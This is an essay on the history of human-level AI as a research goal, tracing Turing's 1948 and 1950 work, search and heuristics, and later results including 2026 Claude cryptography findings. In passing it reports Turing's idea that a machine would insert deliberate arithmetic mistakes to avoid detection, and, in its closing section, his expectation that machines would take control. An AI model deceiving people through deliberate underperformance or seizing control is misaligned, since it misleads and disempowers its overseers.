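# Human-level general intelligence as the goal of AI: how Turing and the early researchers framed it

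## General programs, narrow programs and the human standard

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do things for which people need intelligence. Since the field took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, many of its researchers have had human-level AI as their larger aim, whatever program they were writing at the time. Human-level AI is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, says the founders and many other early researchers had this goal. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in his essay *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2018), attributes it to all the early researchers, however narrow their results. Nilsson's weaker claim is safer. Nilsson, who spent fifty years in the field, also remembers colleagues who cared more about their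 methods than about the tasks, and later ones who preferred to build aids to human thought.

In the 1950s and early 1960s, one program played checkers, another proved theorems, and a third read the stylised magnetic characters on bank cheques, but none could do another's task.

### One machine, many programs

In the 1930s, before anyone had built an electronic computer, the British mathematician Alan Turing imagined a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. A different table makes a machine for a different job. Turing then showed how to write the table itself on the tape, in code, and how to design a single machine that follows any table written this way. This universal machine can carry out any procedure written down for it. Modern computers are universal machines except that their memory is finite. The same laptop can play music and work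 out a tax return because somebody wrote a program for each.

Turing (1950) pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, as he had in a report two years earlier, that, speed aside, a universal machine makes it unnecessary to design a new machine for each computing job. But someone must still program it "afresh" for each job, so a universal machine is not yet an intelligent one. It can carry out any exact procedure, but its universality doesn't help anyone find that procedure, and nobody in 1950 could have written down the procedure by which a person sees the point of a joke.

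Turing thought that the missing program was most of the problem. At his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, he reckoned, some sixty people working for fifty years might write one that could hold its own in conversation, provided they never threw anything away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested building a machine that could learn. (Brooks points out that 3,000 programmer-years is a tiny number beside many software projects of today.)

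Universality gave the early researchers a reason for confidence. If thinking is some kind of procedure, then some program does it, and a computer with enough memory and speed could run that program. According to Nilsson, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, readily believed this. Building such a machine still depends on whether thinking is a procedure and whether somebody can find the program.

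Programs, unlike computers, vary widely in the range of problems they can handle. A task-specific program handles one kind of problem. A car's route planner, for example, can find the way between any two addresses faster than most drivers could, but it can do nothing else. Other writers call such programs "performance programs" or "narrow AI". A general-purpose program is meant to handle many kinds of problem with the same methods. A familiar example is a chat assistant that drafts a letter, explains a clause in a lease and plans a week of meals.

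"General-purpose" describes how a program works, while "human-level" is a standard for how much a machine can do and how well. A general-purpose program may do many things badly, and a machine might conceivably match the range of human abilities by using thousands of task-specific programs and some device for choosing among them.

### Search and the combinatorial explosion

Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) gave the standard explanation of the time for how people can write a program for a problem they do not know how to solve. A computer does, in a sense, only what its programmer tells it to do, but the programmer can tell it to search. If there is a reliable way to check a proposed answer, such as whether the king is in checkmate or whether each line of a proof follows from the ones before, the machine can generate candidates one after another and check each,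 and it will eventually find an answer if one exists. Minsky called such problems well defined and remarked that in one sense they are all trivial.

Search is about as general as a method can be, since the same few instructions work for a puzzle, a theorem or a game. But the number of sequences to check grows very quickly with the number of steps. If a problem takes 10 steps with 30 choices at each, there are 30 × 30 = 900 ways to take the first two steps and about 590 trillion ways to take all ten. A machine that checks a billion sequences a second would need about a week to try them all. For a problem with 20 steps, it would need about 11 trillion years.

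| Steps | 30 choices at each step | 5 choices at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 days | a hundredth of a second |
| 20 | 11 trillion years | 26 hours |
| 30 | more than 10²⁷ years | about 30,000 years |

This rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger is called the combinatorial explosion. Thirty is a realistic figure for chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves. A game of 40 such pairs then has 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million a second would take over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the division gives a figure closer to 10¹⁰⁶. Faster hardware alone could not make it possible to search them all, and Minsky added that even a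 computer made of every particle in the galaxy would not finish.

The right-hand column of the table shows the early researchers' solution, which was to use heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down the number of possibilities a program must try. If a rule can eliminate 25 of the 30 choices at each step, a week of work shrinks to an instant. Chess players have many such rules. Shannon's example was to count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, and to prefer positions with the higher total. This rule is sometimes wrong, because a player who is a queen ahead can still be about to lose. Minsky accepted occasional failures as long as the heuristic improved the program's performance over a variety of problems. The Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists* summarizes two ways Shannon described for a program to look ahead. His "Type A" program examines every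 move to a fixed depth, while "Type B" uses knowledge of chess to follow the promising lines further.

Heuristics slow the explosion but don't end it, as the bottom row of the table shows. Nilsson makes this point against the optimists, but adds that a program often finds an answer long before it reaches the worst case, and that a good answer is often enough, even if it isn't the best. His example is the sliding-tile puzzle, in which a player moves numbered tiles around a frame. The five-by-five version has nearly 10²⁵ reachable arrangements, yet in 1996 Richard Korf and a co-author used a more powerful heuristic to find the shortest solutions to a set of random instances.

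A good heuristic for sliding-tile puzzles is no help in chess. Blind search can be applied to any problem but is hopelessly slow, and the knowledge that speeds it up mostly applies to one subject. So people who want a program that works tend to write one for a specific task, whatever their long-term goal. Minsky doubted that any single simple mechanism would give an efficient and general problem solver. He expected an intelligent machine to need a variety of methods and a way of recognising which kind of problem it faced.

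People who wanted a general machine spent years on board games. Shannon, for example, hoped that chess would act as a "wedge" for problems of greater significance. Chess was a good place to start because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor out of reach, and most people agree that playing it well takes thought. Shannon listed separate machines that might follow, including ones to translate languages, route telephone calls, orchestrate a melody and make logical deductions. He expected the techniques from chess to carry over to them.

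Brooks also gives a more practical reason, that early computers had almost no way to see or act. In the early 1960s, giving a computer a picture meant photographing the scene on film, making a print, fixing it to a rotating drum and reading off the brightness point by point. Games, logic and typed sentences needed none of that. Shannon's hope about technique came true, since searching a tree of possible moves became a basic tool in nearly every branch of early AI and later throughout computer science. But researchers disagreed for decades about whether enough shared techniques would ever add up to a general machine.

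### People as the standard

Early AI researchers had no better standard for intelligence than human beings. Minsky noted in 1961 that there was no generally accepted theory of intelligence, and without one, people were the only clear example of something that could play chess, follow an argument and hold a conversation. Researchers therefore picked tasks that seemed to need intelligence in people and tried to get machines to do them. According to Nilsson, a machine that deserves to be called intelligent must at least do the thinking that humans can do.

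Turing had already seen a weakness in the human standard. A machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is "very different from what a man does". A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and full of mistakes, but no one would conclude that he cannot think. Turing called the objection very strong, but replied that it need not worry us if a machine does measure up to a person. That reply does not cover machines that fall short. Meeting a human standard is good evidence of intelligence, but a machine may fail to meet it only because it is unlike us.

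Researchers also disagreed about what to take from the human example. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, distinguished two approaches. One is to find out how the human intellect works and simulate it, which first requires success in psychology and the study of the brain. The other is to write programs that match what intelligent people do, by any means available. McCarthy thought both would eventually succeed and that the choice between them was "more a race". According to Nilsson, most AI work has followed the second approach.

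How we judge a program depends on whether the goal is to copy human thought or to get results. A program that adds slowly and makes mistakes where people do is a good scientific model of human thought but a bad calculator. Newell and Simon pursued both goals, offering their programs as ways of solving problems and as theories of how people solve them.

Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two researchers in Florida, rejected the human goal altogether. They argued that it is in some ways too modest, since programs already beat people at many things, that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that there are already plenty of humans. The aeroplane comparison is an argument against copying how humans think, but hardly against matching what they can do, because an aeroplane does match a bird in staying up. Nilsson answers that people are plentiful but expensive, so employers will go on wanting machines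 that can do what they now pay people to do. He adds that scientists will also keep building models of the mind in order to understand it. Nilsson seems to have the stronger argument, at least on the economic point.

### Three meanings of "hardest"

People can mean three things when they call human-level generality the hardest task in AI, and these are easy to confuse.

It may mean that generality is the hardest item on a list of things to automate, alongside chess, translation and theorem proving. Anyone who claims this ought to be able to identify generality as a separate item and say how to test for it. The claim could easily be false, because a machine might achieve generality early and still fail at another item.

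The claim that general intelligence is the hardest goal in AI may mean that it includes all the other tasks. A machine that can do everything people do with their minds can, among other things, translate and play chess, so building it cannot be easier than automating the hardest of those tasks. This is true almost by definition, so it is a poor guide to the work involved. The tasks might each be easy but numerous, or one method might work for most of them.

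Calling general intelligence the goal of AI may also mean predicting that it will come last, after narrow programs have taken over one task after another. That order doesn't follow from the fact that the whole can't be finished before its parts. If engineers built a machine that learns as a child does, as Turing suggested, it would have the general ability to learn first and would then learn chess and translation. It would be able to do every task only at the end, but its general ability would have come at the beginning.

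Evidence affects the three claims differently. A program that beats the world chess champion has no bearing on the containment claim. The forecast about order becomes doubtful as soon as a general-purpose program does something that no task-specific program had managed.

### Nine cases, 1948–2005

- **1948:** Turing, in the report *Intelligent Machinery*, considers which tasks to give a machine first.
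- **1950:** Turing proposes the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation.
- **1955:** McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM write the proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College.
- **1957–1969:** Newell and Simon develop the General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a general-purpose program.
- **1958:** McCarthy proposes the Advice Taker, a program with common sense, the everyday knowledge and reasoning that people use without special training.
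- **1965:** The British statistician I. J. Good describes an ultraintelligent machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
- **1965–1990:** DENDRAL and its successors make the case for expert systems, task-specific programs that apply a large stock of rules from human specialists.
- **1972–1974:** Sir James Lighthill reports on AI research in Britain and finds against the general goal.
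- **2005:** Nilsson proposes the employment test, which measures progress by the share of paid human jobs that machines can do, in the years when the old goal was acquiring a new name, artificial general intelligence (AGI).

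## Turing's 1948 report: which tasks to give a machine first

On 20 February 1947, according to the date on his typescript, Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an electronic computer he was designing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, a timeline of his career, describes this as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. The philosopher Jack Copeland reprinted the text, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of Turing's papers.

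Most of the talk was about engineering, especially how to store numbers as pulses of sound in tubes of mercury. The ACE would hold about 200,000 binary digits this way, which Turing compared with the memory of a minnow. Towards the end he took up the complaint that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do. He agreed that people had used computers that way so far, but said they didn't have to, because a program could include instructions for altering itself. After a while its instructions might have changed beyond recognition and still produce the results people wanted, perhaps faster than before. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who has learnt much from a teacher and added much more by his own work, and felt that one would have to call it intelligent.

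Turing also thought it would probably be quite easy to write instructions that would let the ACE beat an average chess player, but that such a win would mean little. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he said, and he saw chess as a place to try this out. He guessed that the brain stores about ten billion binary digits, but that a few million might be enough for real progress in a field as limited as chess. The human opponent's moves would also give the machine the contact with people that it needed. Shannon hoped to apply techniques developed for chess to other tasks, whereas Turing wanted to carry over the ability to learn. He admitted that letting a machine rewrite its own instructions achieved little by itself.

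That autumn he took a year's leave in Cambridge to work on the question. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, wrote in a letter that the ACE so far matched only the lower parts of the brain and that Turing wanted to see how far a machine could match the higher ones. Turing finished his report, *Intelligent Machinery*, in the summer of 1948. Darwin called it a "schoolboy's essay", unsuitable for publication, and it did not appear in print until 1968. Copeland regards it as the first manifesto of AI.

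### A brain without a body

Turing began with the reasons people gave for thinking that no machine could be intelligent. One came from mathematics. He and other logicians had proved that a machine that decides whether theorems are true and never makes a mistake must sometimes fail to answer. Turing replied that intelligence doesn't require infallibility. The story goes that the mathematician Gauss, as a schoolboy, added 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54 almost at once and wrote down 483, presumably because he had noticed that the numbers rise in equal steps. Turing imagined a similar series with one number slightly out of place, which Gauss might well get wrong, while a duller child who added the numbers one by one would get it right.

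Turing wrote that with a universal machine, only the "office work" of programming remains for each new job. A person with pencil, paper and an eraser who strictly follows written rules is in effect a universal machine too. Turing called this a paper machine, and he used it for the experiments in the report because hardly any electronic computers were working yet.

Turing considered making a thinking machine by replacing every part of a man with machinery. Microphones and television cameras could already do the work of ears and eyes. He thought this was probably the "sure" way, but too slow and impracticable. It would be a tremendous undertaking, and the machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which he considered a serious danger to ordinary citizens. Even then it would have no contact with food, sex or sport. He proposed instead to see what could be done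 with a "brain" that had, at most, organs of sight, speech and hearing, and suggested five branches of thought for it to practise on.

| Field | Contact it needs with the outside world | Turing's further remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Games, such as chess, noughts and crosses, bridge and poker | Little | A chess machine need only tell positions apart and announce its moves |
| Learning languages | Too much | The most impressive, because it is the most human |
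| Translating languages | Fairly little | None |
| Cryptography | Little | Perhaps the most rewarding |
| Mathematics | Fairly little | Best kept to branches that make little use of diagrams |

Turing expected cryptography to be rewarding because a codebreaker's problem is so like a physicist's. The enciphering system corresponds to the laws of the universe, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the key for a day to an unknown physical constant. But a digital machine can handle letters much more easily than physics. Turing knew the subject well from breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the war, but he could not mention that work because it was a state secret.

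Turing judged the fields by several standards, so the table gives no single order of difficulty. He ranked them by how little contact with the world they needed, and separately picked out the most impressive and the most rewarding. The goal was a thinking machine, and the five fields were exercises for it. He did not list general intelligence as a sixth. He ruled out learning languages because it seemed to need sense organs and the ability to move around, and did not say that it makes the heaviest demands on the mind.

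### The child's cortex as an unorganised machine

Turing thought it unfair to expect a machine straight from the factory to compete with a university graduate, who has had twenty years or more of contact with other people. He called outside influence on a machine, including teaching, "interference". He planned to start with a machine that could do very little and educate it.

Turing believed that much of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has no settled function in a baby and acquires one through upbringing. Other circuits in the brain, such as those for breathing and sneezing, have definite jobs. He argued that English and French people speak differently because the same parts of their brains have had different training, not because one nation has a better-developed part for English. He called a system whose construction is largely random an unorganised machine. A cortex of this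 kind would be easy to inherit, since it would not need a very complex set of genes. Webster makes the related point in *Unorganized machines and the brain* that DNA doesn't have enough room to specify the position and connections of every nerve cell. Turing added that a wolf born with a human cortex would probably gain nothing from it, because no other wolf could teach the wolf how to use it.

To model this, he imagined a network of identical units wired together at random. Each unit takes a signal of 0 or 1 from each of two others, and a moment later its own value is 0 if both signals are 1, and 1 otherwise. Enough of these units can be wired together to perform any logical operation. But a small random network does nothing interesting on its own. Turing's example with five units passes through three patterns and then alternates between two others forever.

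Turing made such networks teachable by putting a small switch on every connection. In one setting the switch turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In another it blocks the signal and always sends 1. He claimed that with enough units and the right settings, such a network could do any required job, and could even become a universal machine with a limited memory. The claim is false as he stated it because, as Copeland points out, no such network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. An easy fix is to put two switches in a row, so that the second can undo the first's reversal and pass the signal on unchanged. Webster prefers to leave some connections without a switch.

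### Training by pleasure and pain

Children learn largely through rewards and punishments, so Turing designed another machine that could be trained in a similar way, rather than by setting hundreds of switches by hand. It has one input for pleasure and one for pain, and its program has gaps in it. When the machine reaches a gap, it makes a random choice and enters that choice in its program provisionally. A pain signal erases all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

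His worked example has five situations. In each one the machine displays a letter and then moves to one of two possible next situations.

| Situation | Letter | Next situation | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 or 3 | Training |
| 2 | B | 4 or 5 | Training |
| 3 | B | 1 or 2 | Training |
| 4 | A | 3 or 4 | A plain signal from the teacher, neither pleasure nor pain |
| 5 | C | 5 or 1 | A memory that holds a single digit |

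Only the first three situations have gaps that training can fill. Turing's run goes as follows.

1. The machine starts in situation 3 and displays B. It has no entry for what to do next, picks situation 1 at random and pencils that in.
2. In situation 1 it displays A, picks situation 3 at random and pencils that in as well.
3. Both entries now apply, so the machine goes back and forth between 3 and 1, and the letters come out as BABABAB.
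4. After the seventh letter the teacher sends a pain signal, which rubs out both entries.
5. The machine has by now moved to situation 1, where it must choose again. This time it picks 2, and from 2 it picks 4.
6. In situation 4 the teacher's plain signal takes over. While the signal is 1 the machine stays where it is, displaying A again and again. When the teacher changes it to 0, the machine moves to situation 3.
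7. The old entry for 3 has gone, so the machine makes another random choice and moves to 2.

After the pain the letters run ABAAABB. The pain signal ended the loop by making the machine choose again, but it carried no information about what to choose. Since the teacher gave no pleasure, none of the new choices became permanent.

Turing then trained a much larger machine on paper. It had something like 1,000 situations and an outside memory of 2³² binary digits, about half a gigabyte. He first applied pain continuously, so that no choice could last, and watched the machine's visible actions for some thousands of moments. From these he worked out which situation it was in at each moment and reconstructed its whole table, including the gaps. He next decided how to fill the gaps to get the machine he wanted. After that, he let it wander from situation to situation, sending pleasure after each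 right choice and pain after each wrong or irrelevant one.

The result was a universal machine with one kind of instruction. Each instruction lists four places in the memory, P, Q, R and S. The machine reads the digits p and q at P and Q, writes 1 − pq at R, and finds its next instruction at S. The units in the random networks follow the same rule for combining digits, which is enough for any computation that fits in the memory.

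Turing called his technique for training the machine "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was too unlike the way people really teach a child. He first worked out the machine's internal states, then used pleasure and pain to copy in a program he had already written. He had hoped that a machine could build on what it had learnt, for example by using its routine for adding when it learnt to multiply. He also hoped it could learn some things the way people learn irregular verbs, which they use correctly without being able to state the rules. He could picture in some detail how an old routine might become part of a new one, but the experiments were too laborious to do by hand.

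Turing planned to write the teaching policy into an electronic computer, let the system run, and drop in from time to time like an "inspector of schools". According to Copeland, Turing seems never to have used a computer to study his networks, even after he had one at Manchester. In 1954, the year Turing died, Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who did not know about his work, ran the first computer simulations of neural networks. They trained networks of up to 128 units to recognise simple patterns.

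### Discipline and initiative

A universal machine follows any instruction exactly, which Turing called the most extreme form of discipline. If upbringing turned a child into only a universal machine, the adult would have no common sense, would obey the most ridiculous orders, and would sink into a coma when the orders ran out. Discipline is necessary because nobody could communicate properly with a machine that lacked it, but it isn't enough for intelligence. Turing used "initiative" to mean whatever else intelligence requires, and said that this would have to serve as a definition. The definition is thin because it doesn't specify what the missing part is.

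Turing saw two ways to give a machine both discipline and initiative. The "direct method" starts from an ordinary computer, which has complete discipline. Programmers would make it do every kind of job that a machine can do, whether or not this was worth the money, and would gradually leave more of the choices to the machine. Eventually they could write a program whose behaviour followed from a fairly small number of general principles. Once these were general enough, the machine would need no more interference and would have "grown up". The other method starts from an unorganised machine and trains it in discipline and initiative together. Turing thought people should try both.

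The direct method is a plan to reach general intelligence through task-specific programs. Its weak point is that Turing did not explain why writing one program after another should lead anyone to general principles, and even a thousand programs might remain separate. The second method starts with general ability, so Turing cannot have thought that general ability must come after all the narrow abilities.

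Turing guessed that initiative consists mostly of search. Many problems have the form "find a number n such that…", and this includes finding a program for a given job, because a number can encode any program. Trying the numbers in turn is hopeless, as a useful program's number would normally be more than 300 digits long. Turing suggested giving the machine a system of logic and having it search through proofs instead. He also described evolution as a search among combinations of genes, and the human community as a whole as searching for new techniques. Each person spends about twenty years absorbing what others know and may then add a very few discoveries.

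The report closes with a small experiment in which a poor chess player tries to tell whether the opponent in another room is a person or a paper machine. Two years later, Turing extended this idea from chess to conversation in the imitation game.

### The five fields since 1948

Games went roughly as Turing expected. Task-specific programs were beating the best chess players while no machine could hold a sensible conversation, and machines had notable success in advanced mathematics later. He was wrong about what a machine needs to learn a language. In 2020 the American company OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a program that had learned from written text alone, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It had no camera, microphone or limbs, yet it wrote fluent English and could also summarise, answer questions and translate to some extent, without being programmed separately for each task. Some of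 its successors also take in pictures and sound, but programs were already writing fluently before then.

Turing's claim was about the equipment the machine itself would need, and it needed neither eyes nor legs. A defender could still fairly point out that people with bodies wrote the text it learned from, so it benefited indirectly from their senses, and that it needed thousands of times more words than a child hears before starting school. Turing was right when he said in 1947 that a machine must have contact with human beings to adapt to their standards, and text provides that contact without a body.

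Turing listed translation separately from language learning, and for decades people worked on the two separately. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated some sixty Russian sentences into English with 250 words and six rules of grammar. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding shrank. Machine translation improved when programs began to learn from examples, at first by using statistics on documents that existed in two languages. From about 2016 the main services used neural networks, which loosely resemble Turing's unorganised machines.

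General-purpose chat assistants can now translate an ordinary letter or news story between major languages in seconds, and many professional translators spend much of their time correcting machine drafts. The results are less reliable for languages with little written material, and people still check contracts and medical leaflets, where a small mistake can do harm. Machines became this good at translation only after they had learned languages, which is the reverse of what Turing's ranking would suggest.

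Cryptography has begun to look as rewarding as Turing hoped, though the work differs from what he had in mind. Cryptographers now publish their systems and keep only the keys secret, so attackers don't have to infer the system from intercepted messages, and most of their work is mathematics. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its researchers had used one of its models to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

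On 30 November 2026 the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from unreleased Claude models. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Lattice cryptography is secure only if certain problems about the grid, such as finding very short distances between its points, are too hard even for a quantum computer. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptography standards that the US government adopted in 2024. The algorithm is faster than any earlier method for very large keys, but far slower than known attacks at the key sizes in real use. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that a review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, which the group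 called "galactic".

The result still counts against the standards in the long run. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the reviewers found that scaling up the standards in a certain way would add much less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed. They expect better versions of the attack soon, but don't know whether any will threaten the real standards. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in "unstructured" lattices, which lack the regularities that make the two standards efficient. The standards agency NIST (2026) assessed the results and said it remains confident in its standards.

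Turing listed cryptography among the fields a machine could begin on without learning a language. Codebreaking machines of the 1940s worked that way, but the 2026 results came from general-purpose models that had learned language first.

There may be more to come. US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries with implications for cryptography already in use, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. The agencies saw no immediate or widespread threat. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) warns against confusing these discoveries with the published lattice papers. The government has not said which algorithms the discoveries affect, so outside cryptographers cannot yet check them.

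## Turing's 1950 test: conversation as a sample of every intellectual field

The small experiment at the end of the 1948 report tested a machine on chess alone. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950, replaced chess with a typed conversation on any subject the questioner likes.

Turing opened his 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and if those followed ordinary usage, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. Within a paragraph he replaced it with a closely related question in clearer words. Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he continued to discuss it in radio broadcasts over the next two years.

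### The rules of the game

Turing first describes the imitation game with three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a questioner (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. They communicate by teleprinter so that C can't judge by their voices. The man tries to make C choose wrongly, for instance by describing a woman's haircut when C asks about his hair. The woman tries to help C, probably by telling the truth. Writing that she is the woman does little to help, because the man can write the same.

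Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the questioner would now decide wrongly as often as when the players were a man and a woman. His only criterion is that comparison, with no fixed pass mark or time limit. If questioners are wrong in 40% of the games between a man and a woman, a machine does well enough when they are wrong in 40% of its games.

Turing is less clear about whom the machine should imitate. Read literally, his paper has the machine replace a man who was pretending to be a woman, and some scholars conclude that the machine must do the same. But a few pages later Turing has the machine compete against a man instead of a woman. Copeland, in an introduction to the paper, thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted a machine to impersonate a woman in particular. On this reading, the game between the man and the woman sets the score that the machine has to match.

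Turing allowed only digital computers in the imitation game. A looser rule might have let in a person grown from a single skin cell, and he did not think growing one would count as building a thinking machine. Since digital computers are universal machines, his question became whether a suitable program exists.

### Sonnets, sums and chess

Turing liked the typed conversation because it draws a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual abilities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, or in penalising a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast about their strength or beauty, but the interrogator can't ask them to demonstrate it.

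The interrogator may ask about any intellectual subject, and Turing's sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. Asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge in Scotland, the player answers, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it waits about 30 seconds and gives 105,621, though the correct sum is 105,721. It then takes 15 seconds to find a checkmate with a rook. Turing doesn't mention the arithmetic error, but it may be deliberate, since he writes later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would introduce mistakes into its arithmetic to avoid being identified.

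Turing thought that questions and answers could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The game calls for breadth because the interrogator, C, chooses the subjects after the engineers have finished their work, so they can't prepare for a short list. Suppose a machine can cope with nine subjects out of ten. If C raises one subject at random, there is a 90% chance that the machine can cope with it, but if C raises thirty, the chance that it can cope with all of them falls to about 4%. The machine needs about the range of an ordinary person, who has gaps too, so it can refuse to write a sonnet, as in Turing's sample dialogue.

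The interrogator, C, can also question the machine in depth on one subject. Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon at Manchester, had declared in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replied that nobody could be sure what a machine feels without being the machine, and that the same is true of other people, whom we politely assume to think. He imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. To answer this way, it has to know something about Dickens, the weather and what people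 find flattering.

Turing's test treats general intelligence as including the separate intellectual abilities. He did not claim that general intelligence was harder to achieve than all of those abilities, or that it would come last.

Turing answered people who thought that no machine could have "as much diversity of behaviour as a man". He wrote that they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, each built for a very limited purpose and useless for a slightly different one. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Turing blamed the narrowness of machines on their small storage, and said that to deny them diversity of behaviour was just to deny them storage. But a large store is no use until somebody works out what to put in it, and Turing conceded as much at the end of the paper, where he called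 the problem mainly one of programming.

### The forecast for the year 2000

Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular individuals, points out that these figures are part of Turing's prediction, though many people take them for the pass mark. Turing expected machines to fool the questioner in at least 30% of games, but Copeland found writers who had this backwards and gave the figure as 70%.

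A store of 10⁹ binary digits is about 125 megabytes, roughly 6,000 times the capacity Turing gave for the computer at Manchester, where he then worked. He put the brain's capacity between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ digits, thought the lower figures more likely, and guessed that most of it held visual memories. The sixty programmers he imagined, working for fifty years with no days off, would write about 1.1 billion digits, enough to fill that store.

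In 2000, machines were still far from passing Turing's test. The best-known public contest was the Loebner Prize, which a New York businessman founded in 1991, offering $100,000 for the first program to pass. At the January 2000 contest, according to Copeland's notes in the collected Turing papers, judges mistook people for computers ten times but never mistook a computer for a person. The judges met the contestants one at a time, which made the contest harder for the programs because judges determined not to be fooled tend to call everybody a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that the organisers discontinued the contest in 2020 without ever awarding the grand prize.

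Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Many people now speak that way about chat assistants, but others still dispute that these systems think.

### A child machine and two places to start

Turing wanted a faster method than having sixty people write the program by hand. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so it might be easier to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He did not expect the first child program to be right. The experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learnt, change it and try again, in a process similar to evolution through mutation. He expected this to be faster than evolution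 because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

Turing's 1948 experiments had shown him the limits of training by pleasure and pain, and in 1950 he explained them. If rewards and punishments are the only signals, a pupil can receive no more information than the number of signals the teacher sends. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. A machine therefore needs a second channel, without reward or punishment, for receiving facts and orders in some language. Turing sketched a machine that has built-in rules of logic and accepts whatever the teacher says as true. When the teacher tells it to do its homework, it concludes that it should start.

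In the paper's last paragraph, Turing stated his larger goal, that machines would eventually compete with men "in all purely intellectual fields". He then asked which fields were best to start with. He said many people favoured something very abstract, such as chess. Another approach was to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English, pointing at things and naming them as one does for a child. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

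In 1948 Turing had ruled out learning a language as a starting point, because it needed too much contact with the world. He seems to have changed his mind partly because of Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. He wrote that her education showed teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means, so there was no need to worry much about the machine's legs and eyes. This idea is closer to how language models learned than anything in the 1948 report. He also guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, which was much too low.

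Turing gave narrow tasks a modest role. He saw chess as a possible first lesson for a machine that would go on to learn other things, and he did not suggest that a collection of finished chess and translation programs would amount to a mind.

### The talks of 1951 and 1952

In a talk from about 1951, Turing proposed that a schoolmaster who knows nothing about the machine's insides should teach it, while the mechanic who built it may only keep it running or return it to an earlier state. Otherwise the mechanic could arrange the lessons to turn the machine into something he had designed beforehand, which Turing called a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside. His own 1948 experiment, in which he trained a paper machine to follow a program he had already written, would also count as cheating by this standard.

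In the same talk, Turing also considered machines that surpass humans. Once machines had begun to think, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He gave little argument that machines would surpass humans so quickly, but Good supplied one in 1965.

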